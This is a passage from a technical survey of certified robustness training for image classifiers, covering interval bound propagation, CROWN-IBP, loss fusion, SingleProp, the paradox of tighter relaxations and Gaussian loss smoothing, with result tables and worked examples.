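| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 68.97% | 66.06% |

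For the largest gain, at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout instead of moving to IBP, and they also used the linear bound for the final check. The result only matches the 46.11% Wong and colleagues had reached with a single network, although the standard error is about three points lower.

Part of CROWN-IBP's gain on MNIST at 0.4 comes from training for 200 epochs instead of IBP's 100, although the longer schedule made IBP itself worse. On IBP's schedule, CROWN-IBP reached 12.84%, still two points better than IBP.

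The IBP figure at 8/255 is also higher than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues published. Zhang and colleagues learned from them that the published network had trained on an additional adversarial loss. A network trained without that loss left 73.52% of the images uncertified when checked with IBP alone, and 72.91% when checked with the exact solver. In the earlier comparison with linear relaxations, the certified accuracy of pure IBP at 8/255 should therefore be about 27% rather than 32%, which roughly halves its lead over the 21.78% of Wong and colleagues.

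CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds also made training more reliable than IBP. Across ten small MNIST networks trained without the ordinary loss at a radius of 0.4, the worst certified error fell from 37.42% to 24.56%, while the median fell only from 18.89% to 18.57%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of eight medium networks failed almost completely under IBP with one of the κ schedules, with a certified error of 97.93%. The worst CROWN-IBP network on the same schedule had 76.66%.

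### Measured training times

With ten classes, CROWN-IBP could be up to nine times slower than IBP by operation count, but the measured difference was much smaller. The times below are total training times in seconds on one GPU, except in the last row, where training used four GPUs. The relaxation is that of Wong and colleagues with 50 random projections.

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP ÷ IBP | Relaxation |
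|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 245 | 371 | 1.5 | 1,708 |
| MNIST, wide convolutions | 1,032 | 3,649 | 3.5 | 160,794 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 734 | 1,148 | 1.6 | 2,372 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1,407 | 4,137 | 2.9 | 51,145 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 40,496 | 91,288 | 2.3 | not run |

The ratio stays below nine because CROWN-IBP computes the linear bound only while ε is rising, and because its larger matrix products use a GPU more efficiently than IBP's small ones. Even with the projections, the relaxation took 156 times as long as IBP on the second MNIST network.

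### Loss fusion

The factor K − 1 is tolerable for ten classes but not for hundreds. With 200 classes, the backward pass would carry 199 rows for every image. A group including Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi removed this factor in 2020 with a technique called loss fusion.

The robust loss needs only one number per image. The cross-entropy loss is ln S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ). CROWN-IBP bounds each difference yᵢ − yₜ separately. Loss fusion treats S as the network's single output and starts the backward pass there, with one row. It bounds the exponential like any other activation. Because the exponential curves upwards, the straight line joining its values at the two ends of an interval is an upper bound on that interval. The logarithm never decreases, so the logarithm of an upper bound on S is an upper bound on the loss.

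Suppose two wrong classes have differences x and −x, with x in [−1, 1]. Separate bounds put both differences at 1, which gives a loss of ln(1 + 2e), about 1.86, even though x and −x cannot both equal 1. Over [−1, 1], the upper line for e^z is 1.54 + 1.18z. When loss fusion adds the lines for z = x and z = −x, the x terms cancel, so S, the sum inside the logarithm, is at most 4.09. The loss is then at most 1.41, which is the exact maximum.

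Loss fusion is never looser than separate bounds when both methods use the same limits on the differences. In practice the limits differ, because loss fusion takes the input interval for each exponential from IBP to avoid a backward pass for each difference. If IBP had returned [−2, 2] for both differences in the example, the fused bound on the loss would be 2.14, which is looser than the 1.86 from accurate separate bounds.

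With loss fusion, the number of classes no longer had much effect on how long CROWN-IBP took relative to IBP. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) timed both methods on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. While ε was rising, an epoch of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as an IBP epoch, depending on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the ratio was 1.4 to 1.8.

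The 2020 work used loss fusion to train networks on TinyImageNet at a radius of 1/255. After 800 epochs, its best network had a standard error of 72.18% and a certified error of 84.14%, so it certified about 16% of the images, while random guessing would classify 0.5% correctly.

The looser bounds from loss fusion raised certified error. In 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues measured a certified error of 68.02% for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and 76.11% with it. With a better architecture, the figures were 66.93% and 68.8%. The increase was largest at 2/255, where training relies on the linear bound to the end. There, certified error was 43.61% without loss fusion and 60.44% with it.

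### Why intervals explode at initialisation

CROWN-IBP replaced IBP's wide early intervals with tighter ones, but it still needed a long warm-up. The best CIFAR-10 runs took 3,200 epochs, or 2,000 with loss fusion. Shi and colleagues found that IBP's early intervals are wide partly because of the random weights with which training starts.

Take a layer in which every neuron has n inputs, and draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let the interval of input j have width dⱼ. Under IBP the interval of output i has width

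Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| dⱼ.

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so the affine layer multiplies the average width by nσ√(2/π). A common choice is to give the weights variance 1/n, so that σ = 1/√n. The factor is then

n × (1/√n) × √(2/π) = √(2n/π).

A ReLU halves the average width. To see why, pair each interval [l, u] with its mirror image [−u, −l], which is equally likely because the weights are symmetric around zero. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, the widths of the two intervals after the ReLU always add up to u − l. On average each keeps half. One ReLU followed by one affine layer therefore multiplies the average width by

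½√(2n/π) = √(n/(2π)).

If every layer has n = 1,024 inputs, each ReLU and the affine layer after it together widen the intervals by a factor of 12.8. The total factor is 163 after two such steps, about 26,600 after four and 4.3 million after six. Suppose the input box has ε = 8/255, so each input interval has width 0.063. The first affine layer has no ReLU before it and widens the intervals by a factor of 25.5, to 1.6. Six layers later they are about 7 million wide.

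For a given σ, the typical size of the network's ordinary values grows with √n, because their positive and negative terms largely cancel, while the widths of IBP's intervals grow with n. With variance 1/n, each layer shrinks the ordinary values by about 30% and widens the intervals by a factor of 12.8.

In practice, programs often draw the weights from a uniform distribution with a smaller variance, which gives a factor of √n/4 for a layer with n inputs. The layers in Shi and colleagues' seven-layer convolutional network have 27, 576, 1,152 or 32,768 inputs, for which they list factors of 1.3, 6.0, 8.5 and 45.3. Multiplying the factors for the layers after the first gives growth by a factor of roughly 117,000 by the last hidden layer.

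### IBP initialisation

The remedy follows from the same formula. Shi and colleagues choose σ so that a ReLU and an affine layer together leave the average width unchanged:

(n/2) × σ√(2/π) = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/n.

For n = 1,024, the standard deviation falls from 0.031 to 0.0024. The measured factor was between 1.00 and 1.01 for every layer size, as intended.

This keeps the robust loss in a range where gradient descent can work, but it doesn't make IBP more accurate. At initialisation, with biases at zero, smaller weights shrink the true range and the IBP interval by the same factor, so the propagation tightness stays the same.

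The smaller weights also shrink the ordinary values, by a factor of about 18 per layer when n = 1,024. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may harm early warm-up, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary.

### Dead neurons, batch normalisation and two penalties

Another problem with IBP training, which long warm-ups had partly hidden, got worse as warm-ups became shorter. Gradient descent can lower the robust loss by permanently switching neurons off, which reduces what the network can represent. This lowers the loss because a ReLU that is off for the whole box outputs exactly 0, so its interval has no width and doesn't loosen the bounds of later layers, while a ReLU that is always on passes its full width along.

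Batch normalisation counters it. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images and apply them to both ends of each interval. The subtraction moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer neurons end up always off. Earlier certified networks had used batch normalisation after some layers, but Shi and colleagues put it after every layer except the output. After training with their full method, 76% of the neurons were always off and 21% always on. Without batch normalisation, the shares were 91% and 7%.

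They also add two penalties to the loss during the warm-up:

- The width penalty applies when the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as the average input interval.
- The balance penalty applies when the neurons that are always on contribute much more or much less to a layer than those that are always off. It compares their contributions to the mean and the variance of the interval centres and tolerates a ratio between ½ and 2.

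The weight on both penalties falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the rest of the training is plain IBP.

Batch normalisation rescales each layer, and Shi and colleagues found that this only partly undoes IBP initialisation. They measured the logarithm of the growth in bound width from the input to the last layer. After the first epoch, it was 16.29 with the usual initial weights and 11.56 with theirs. Within a few epochs, the values were 11.90 and 11.24 respectively.

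The parts of the method contributed unequally to the final result. In 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP without batch normalisation had a certified error of 69.43%. Normalising the convolutional layers lowered the error only to 69.21%, but normalising the fully connected layer as well lowered it to 67.01%. Adding only IBP initialisation then raised it slightly, to 67.63%. Adding only the two penalties instead gave 66.34%, and adding both the penalties and the initialisation gave 65.58%. The derivation explains the starting problem well, but batch normalisation did more to solve that problem than the initialisation based on the derivation.

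### Cost per step and number of steps

Research in these years changed the time per epoch and the number of epochs separately. The table compares runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with nearly the same seven-layer network. The long runs used four GPUs, and their hours are totals across all four. Shi and colleagues estimated the hours for the short runs from epochs measured on one GPU.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch, ε rising | Seconds per epoch, ε at target | GPU-hours | Certified error |
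|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, long schedule | 3,200 | – | – | 45.0 | 70.81% |
| CROWN-IBP, long schedule | 3,200 | – | – | 101.4 | 66.94% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, long schedule | 2,000 | – | – | 58.2 | 66.62% |
| IBP, short schedule | 160 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 2.4 | 67.01% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, short schedule | 160 | 78.5 | 54.8 | 3.0 | 69.67% |
| Shi and colleagues | 160 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 2.6 | 65.58% |

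All the short runs use batch normalisation after every hidden layer, and their errors are averages over five runs. An ordinary training epoch took 30.0 seconds, so the overhead while ε was rising was 0.8 for IBP, 1.1 for the method of Shi and colleagues, and 1.6 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion.

The time per epoch barely changed over these years. An IBP epoch took about 51 GPU-seconds in the long training run and 55 in the short one. Shi and colleagues' penalties added some computation to each epoch, but their method took 17 times less computation overall than the long IBP run because it used 20 times fewer epochs.

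Much of the saving with loss fusion on ten classes also came from training for fewer epochs. Between the two long CROWN-IBP runs, total training time fell by 43% and the number of epochs fell by 37.5%, so the average epoch was only about 8% faster, though the networks were not quite identical.

Plain IBP with full batch normalisation achieves most of the reduction in training epochs on its own. In 160 epochs it came within half a percentage point of the 2,000-epoch result. On TinyImageNet its error was 82.84% after 80 epochs, compared with the earlier 84.14% after 800, and the full method of Shi and colleagues reached 82.36%. Cutting the CIFAR-10 schedule from 160 epochs to 70 still raised the error of their method from 65.58% to 68.81%.

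With a short schedule and batch normalisation, the tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP no longer helped at 8/255. With loss fusion, its error was more than two points higher than plain IBP's. Without loss fusion, its error was 66.93%, about the same as IBP's. Adding the new initialisation and penalties to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that its bounds are tight enough early in training without them, and that it favours dead neurons less because a linear bound is also exact for neurons that are always on.

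Linear bounds still gave better results at 2/255. Shi and colleagues' best result was 47.15%, compared with 43.61% for CROWN-IBP trained without loss fusion and with the linear bound kept to the end.

### One extra pass instead of two

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, tried to reduce the time per step instead. By their count, IBP takes three times as much computation as standard training, because it needs one forward pass for the ordinary values and two more for the bounds. Their method, SingleProp, needs only one extra pass, which would reduce the total to twice that of standard training.

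The figure of three comes from counting passes, not from timing them. Shi and colleagues timed three architectures on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and found that an IBP epoch took between 1.5 and 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one. Gowal and colleagues had measured 2.3. Boopathy and colleagues also describe CROWN-IBP as nine times slower than IBP, but that is the theoretical maximum, and the measured ratio was between 1.5 and 3.5.

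SingleProp centres each neuron's interval, [z − v, z + v], on the neuron's ordinary value z. This saves a pass because only the half-width v has to be propagated. In the simpler of its two versions, the half-width after a ReLU is v if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off and (z + v)/2 if it is unstable. Multiplying these half-widths by |W| gives v for the next layer.

SingleProp computes half-widths by the same rule as IBP, but uses the network's ordinary outputs as the centres. For example, if z = 0.5 and v = 1, the input interval is [−0.5, 1.5], and ReLU maps it to [0, 1.5], with centre 0.75 and half-width 0.75. SingleProp uses the same half-width but a centre of 0.5, so its interval is [−0.25, 1.25], which leaves out the values between 1.25 and 1.5.

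The interval is therefore not sound, and SingleProp trains on an estimate of the robust loss. As with random projections, the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training. Boopathy and colleagues found that the centres were off by tiny amounts in trained networks, but they report no such check for the start of training, when intervals are wide and many neurons are unstable.

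The other version imitates Fast-Lin's parallel lines and gives wider intervals at unstable neurons. Boopathy and colleagues used the simpler version on MNIST at 0.3 and the Fast-Lin version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with IBP as the verifier for all networks:

| Network | IBP, seconds per epoch | SingleProp, seconds per epoch | Speed-up | Certified accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
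| MNIST, medium | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, wide | 87.7 | 53.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 14.8 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 43.7 | 21.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The speed-up is larger than the factor of 1.5 expected from the number of passes. Based on the same count, memory use should fall by a factor of 1.5. Standard accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 2.4 points on three of the five networks, but rose slightly on the other two.

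Certified error rose most on the large CIFAR-10 network, from 74.32% to 78.06%. Both figures are high for that architecture because Boopathy and colleagues did not have the resources to train for 3,200 epochs and trained for 350. In the same year, Shi and colleagues reached 65.58% with nearly the same network in 160 epochs, using the full IBP computation in every step.

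## 2021 to 2024: why tighter relaxations often trained less robust networks

By 2021 several groups had found that, at large perturbation radii, training with IBP produced more robust networks than training with tighter bounds, but their comparisons often changed the network or the training loss as well as the bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same networks with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Tighter relaxations usually gave lower certified accuracy, which the paper calls the paradox of certified training.

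### Five relaxations on the same networks

The comparison covers IBP, CROWN, Fast-Lin (whose bounds match those of Wong and Kolter), hBox, and a purely linear form of CROWN-IBP that trains on the linear bound throughout instead of switching to IBP. Like the linear methods, hBox treats affine layers and always-on ReLUs exactly, but it gives each unstable ReLU the plain interval [0, u].

Jovanović and colleagues ranked the relaxations by tightness, using each one to certify the test images on an ordinarily trained MNIST network at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. The score is the area under the curve of the percentage of images certified against radius, so the maximum is 7. The other columns give certified accuracy after training, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for street-view house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. "Dense" means fully connected and "conv." means convolutional.

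| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 35.0% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
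| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

IBP comes first in five of the six columns and trails by less than a point in the other. Some of its leads are less certain than they look. Its 74.0% on the dense MNIST network is the best of ten random seeds. The average was 70.7%, about the same as the single CROWN-IBP run. On CIFAR-10, IBP trained for 3,200 epochs, while Fast-Lin and hBox trained for 240 and used random projections. The convolutional MNIST column is the most reliable evidence, because every method trained for 200 epochs and IBP's results varied by only about half a point between seeds.

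The paradox also depends on the radius. On the dense MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, Fast-Lin certified 92.5% of the images, CROWN 91.6% and IBP 89.5%. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii. This agrees with the earlier results for linear bounds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### The optimiser as the suspect

Switching from IBP to hBox lowered accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network from 86.8% to 83.7%, which suggests a problem with the optimiser. hBox is tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. This holds for the network with the highest certified accuracy under IBP, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good, and a perfect optimiser would lose nothing by switching. The same argument applies whenever one relaxation is tighter than another on every network.

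The argument does not cover CROWN, because CROWN's bounds are not always tighter than IBP's. It also concerns the best accuracy on a fixed set of images, whereas training minimises a loss on one set and the table reports accuracy on another. Still, it is a reason to examine the shape of the loss that the bounds produce, rather than the size of the bounds. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of that shape, continuity and sensitivity.

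### A bound that jumps

A loss is continuous if a small enough change in the weights always produces a small change in the loss. CROWN breaks this rule even with one neuron. Let x range over [−1, 1], let the only trainable parameter be w, and let

output = ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the input to the ReLU runs from w − 1 to w + 1, so the neuron is unstable and the network's smallest output is 1. When w is just below 0, the negative end is farther from zero, so CROWN uses the lower line 0, and the lower bound is 1. When w is just above 0, CROWN uses the line z, whose smallest value is w − 1, and the lower bound is w.

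As w passes 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays the same. If the output is the margin in a two-class network, the robust loss jumps from ln(1 + e^−1), about 0.31, to ln 2, about 0.69. The gradient does not reflect the jump, because the slope of the bound is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

In a large network, a jump can occur wherever a neuron's interval becomes symmetric around zero. The purely linear CROWN-IBP has the same jumps because it chooses its lines the same way. hBox jumps when a neuron becomes always on, because it then replaces the neuron's interval with the exact relation. IBP and Fast-Lin have no jumps. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), approaches 1 as l rises to 0 and 0 as u falls to 0, so its lines approach the exact ones continuously.

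### A bound that curves

Fast-Lin has a different problem, which the same neuron shows. Its slope is (1 + w)/2 and the smallest input to the ReLU is w − 1, so the lower bound on the output is

(1 + w)(w − 1)/2 + 1 = (1 + w²)/2.

This curve has a valley at w = 0, where the bound is 0.5. An optimiser that maximises the bound moves left from w = −0.2 and right from w = 0.2. With just one neuron, IBP gives the exact bound, 1, for every w in this range.

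Deeper layers compound the curvature. The limits l and u of a later neuron already depend on the weights through curves like this one. The slope of its relaxation is the ratio u/(u − l), and the backward pass multiplies such ratios together. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient, hold everything else fixed, and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. They define sensitivity as an upper bound on the degree of those polynomials.

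For IBP and hBox, the sensitivity is 1, so the bounds are made of straight pieces. For Fast-Lin and CROWN on a network with H hidden layers of M neurons, it is

2 × 3^(H−1) × M^H.

With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this gives 60,000. The linear form of CROWN-IBP gives about 20,000, because its hidden-layer limits come from IBP. Both figures are worst cases. A high degree leaves room for many local optima where gradient descent can stop, but does not prove that they exist.

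### Experiment and correlation

Measurements on real networks confirmed that the jumps and curves occur. When Jovanović and colleagues trained the dense MNIST network, hBox's loss jumped mostly near the start, when many ReLUs were changing state, and CROWN's jumped later. Fast-Lin was highly sensitive from early in training. The researchers also gave examples of each defect causing gradient descent to stop at a poor solution, but they chose the small networks in these examples from a random sample for illustrating the effect best.

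None of this proves that the defects cause the lower accuracy. IBP is the only one of the five relaxations whose loss is both continuous and insensitive, so any other property unique to IBP would fit the table equally well. The two labels also don't predict the order of the other four. CROWN-IBP has both defects, but on the dense MNIST network it beat hBox and Fast-Lin, which have one each. The labels are also the same at every ε, although IBP loses its lead at small radii. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that counting the jumps and comparing the actual degrees might explain more than yes-or-no labels do.

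They repeated the MNIST runs with other initial weights, learning rates, optimisers and amounts of data, and concluded that the order of the methods was fairly consistent. In one exception, doubling the learning rate reduced IBP's accuracy on the dense network to 61.1%, level with CROWN's 61.0% and well below CROWN-IBP's 70.3%.

A more controlled test compared loosened versions of IBP. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount ω at both ends before each ReLU. The other widens each end by an amount that climbs from 0 to ω and then drops back, repeating F times for each unit that the endpoint moves. The second version is always at least as tight, but its bounds jump whenever the added amount drops. With ω = 1 on the convolutional MNIST network, the fixed version reached 80.0%, while the jumping version reached 81.8% with F = 1, 79.9% with F = 100 and only 57.0% with F = 1,000.

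The intervals in the jumping versions have about the same average width, so looseness cannot explain the fall. But between jumps, each limit moves 1 + ωF times as fast as the original, or 1,001 times as fast at every ReLU layer when F = 1,000. The test shows that a sufficiently jagged loss ruins training, but not that CROWN's loss is that jagged.

Also in 2021, Lee, Lee and colleagues tested a related explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, using CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They measured how much the loss varied along the gradient and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. IBP had the smoothest loss. Training with Wong and Kolter's bounds started with a much lower loss than IBP (0.85 compared with 1.64) but ended with a slightly higher test error under perturbation (73.91% compared with 73.19%).

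Lee and colleagues then designed a method with bounds about as tight as those of linear CROWN-IBP. It sets more of the slopes at unstable neurons to zero, which smooths the loss. Its error was 70.92%, against 75.82% for linear CROWN-IBP. This is better evidence that smoothness matters than a ranking of existing methods, because smoothness improved while tightness stayed roughly the same. But the new slopes also change which networks get tighter bounds, so smoothness may not account for the whole gain.

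Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the existing relaxations by systematically combining different upper and lower lines to remove the jumps or reduce the sensitivity. None of the resulting relaxations beat IBP on either MNIST network. Removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bounds.

### Smoothing the loss instead of the bounds

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* attributed the paradox to optimisation, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) noted that nobody knew whether solving the harder optimisation problems would produce better networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this by keeping the tight bounds and changing the loss given to the optimiser.

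Gaussian Loss Smoothing replaces the loss L at weights θ with its average over nearby weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + δ),

where each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The same averaging turns CROWN's jump in the one-neuron example into a slope. With σ = 0.1, the averaged bound is 0.98 at w = −0.2, then 0.85, 0.54 and 0.27 at steps of 0.1, and 0.22 at w = 0.2. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere as long as the original doesn't grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local optima shallower.

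The value of σ matters. In plots for a small trained network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. (The training runs nevertheless began with σ = 0.001.)

Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. One, Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE), computes the loss with a random perturbation added to the weights and again with the same perturbation subtracted, then combines many such differences to estimate the smoothed gradient. PGPE never differentiates the bound, but most runs need 256 loss evaluations per step, which cover only 128 directions in a space with thousands of weights.

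Randomised Gradient Smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at perturbed weights, and two samples are enough in practice. Unlike PGPE, it doesn't properly smooth a jump. At w = 0 in the one-neuron example, half of the samples have slope 0 and half have slope 1, so their average is 0.5, while the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5. Balauca and colleagues concede that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss. When RGS helps, removing discontinuities is therefore not enough to explain why.

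### The relaxations compared again

They first trained small networks, with 5,200 weights for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. They certified all of them with the same branch-and-bound verifier, so that no network had the advantage of being certified with the bounds used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy after training with ordinary gradients and then with PGPE.

| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN-IBP, ordinary | CROWN-IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
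|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 70.55% | 71.95% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 35.75% | 37.51% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.66% | 21.40% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

IBP has the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, but CROWN does with PGPE, partly because IBP gets three to four points worse. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, unlike the ordinary runs. Compared with the best ordinary result, CROWN with PGPE is 0.3 points better on MNIST at 0.1 and 1.3 points better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but about three points worse at each of the larger radii.

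PGPE doesn't need the gradient of the bound, so it can also train with α-CROWN, a tighter version of CROWN that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines for each input. On an MNIST network with 1,100 weights, this raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15% but took more than three times as many GPU-hours per epoch.

RGS made larger networks possible. On a five-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 281,000 weights, at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with ordinary CROWN and 54.91% with smoothed CROWN. Ordinary CROWN already beat IBP, so the paradox did not arise here, and smoothing contributed only 1.75 of the 9.55 points gained. On MNIST at 0.1, smoothing contributed most of the gain. IBP reached 95.82%, ordinary CROWN 95.95% and smoothed CROWN 97.15%.

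Smoothing did not remove the paradox at large radii. On the five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with smoothed CROWN gave a network that could be certified on 25.25% of the images, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Training first with IBP and then with smoothed CROWN gave 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large ε makes so many neurons unstable that the network needs IBP's strong regularisation to remain certifiable. This cause would be separate from the shape of the loss, and they say they may not have found all the causes.

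### What later papers made of it

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) also trains with tighter sets. It encloses the outputs in zonotopes, as DiffAI could, and uses a set of gradients instead of a single one. The method gives direct control over the size of the output set. The paper reports results competitive with leading robust training methods, so tight bounds need not make training fail.

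Papers from 2026 still start from the original finding. Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations consistently perform worse than IBP. That claim is too strong given the results at small radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the preference for IBP in training to its favourable optimisation properties, but also credits tighter relaxations with greater representational power. Branch-and-bound verifiers still work better with tighter bounds because the network's weights no longer change during verification.

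Kaulen and colleagues retuned the IBP-based methods in 2026 and found much less progress in recent years than earlier papers had claimed, especially at large radii. They didn't test smoothed CROWN, but their finding is a reason for caution about that method's narrow leads. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, smoothed CROWN led MTL-IBP, which combines IBP with adversarial training, by 1.1 points.

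### The price of a usable tight bound

Smoothing with RGS only doubles the computation CROWN needs, and most of the total goes into CROWN's bounds. The table compares total training time on the five-layer networks, in hours on one type of GPU. The CROWN figures are calculated from the reported time per epoch and the length of the schedule, and the time for ordinary CROWN is estimated as half the smoothed time.

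| Method | MNIST at 0.1, GPU-hours | Certified accuracy | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, GPU-hours | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.17 | 95.82% | 1 | 45.36% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.67 | 96.25% | 3.2 | 53.81% |
| CROWN | about 35 | 95.95% | about 175 | 53.16% |
| CROWN with RGS | about 70 | 97.15% | about 350 | 54.91% |

PGPE is far slower than RGS. Balauca and colleagues estimate that one epoch on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network takes 48 GPU-hours with PGPE and 2.2 with RGS. In a separate MNIST test, the small network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02% from adversarial training before PGPE was applied. PGPE raised it to 94.19% in 304 GPU-hours with 256 evaluations per step, and to 94.50% in 1,192 GPU-hours with 1,024 evaluations per step.

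Computing a tighter bound is worthwhile only if the optimiser can use it. On MNIST, ordinary CROWN took about 200 times as long as IBP and gained 0.13 points. Adding smoothing doubled CROWN's time and gained another 1.20 points.

The same computation could also be used to train a larger network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% certified accuracy when trained with smoothed CROWN. A seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights reached 55.99% with IBP and 63.24% with MTL-IBP, but it was too large for Balauca and colleagues to train with CROWN.

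## 2023 and 2024: how width, depth and training change the tightness of interval bounds

Jovanović and colleagues offered an explanation for why tight bounds are hard to train with, but not for why the loosest bounds work so well. In 2023, Mao and colleagues attributed that success to IBP training itself, which changes the weights until the interval bounds are almost exact. A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached a propagation tightness of 0.98, so its IBP intervals were about 2% wider than the optimal ones. Mao and colleagues also worked out what a network must lose for its bounds to be this tight.

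### When interval bounds are exact

The analysis starts with linear networks, which have no activation functions, because both kinds of bound then have simple formulas. With two weight matrices and an input box of radius ε, now a vector with one entry per input, the optimal output box has radius |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP box has radius |W₂||W₁|ε.

An input xⱼ reaches an output yᵢ through every hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of the two weights along it. The formulas differ because the exact calculation adds these products, while IBP adds their absolute values. The two sums have the same size only if all the nonzero products have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of input and output, IBP is exact on every box, and Mao and colleagues call the network propagation invariant.

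Consider two linear networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- Network A has h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂.
- Network B has h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

| Connection | A, through h₁ and h₂ | A, exact and IBP size | B, through h₁ and h₂ | B, exact and IBP size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to y₁ | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
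| x₂ to y₁ | −1 and −1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 2 |
| x₁ to y₂ | −1 and −4 | 5 and 5 | 1 and −1 | 0 and 2 |
| x₂ to y₂ | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Network A meets the condition. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], IBP gives [−5, 5] for y₁ and [−8, 8] for y₂, and both intervals are exact. Network B is the mixing step from the worked example, applied twice. Two of its connections have paths that cancel, so IBP gives [−4, 4] for each output, but the true range is [−2, 2].

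### Why the condition restricts a network

The condition restricts how the signs of the weights combine. A network with only positive weights always meets it, but a network with some negative weights, such as network A, can meet it too.

Suppose no weight is zero. Four paths connect two inputs to two outputs through one hidden neuron. The product of all four path products contains each of the neuron's four weights twice, so it is positive. In a propagation invariant network, each overall connection has the same sign as its paths. The product of the four overall connections is therefore also positive, so the signs of any three determine the sign of the fourth.

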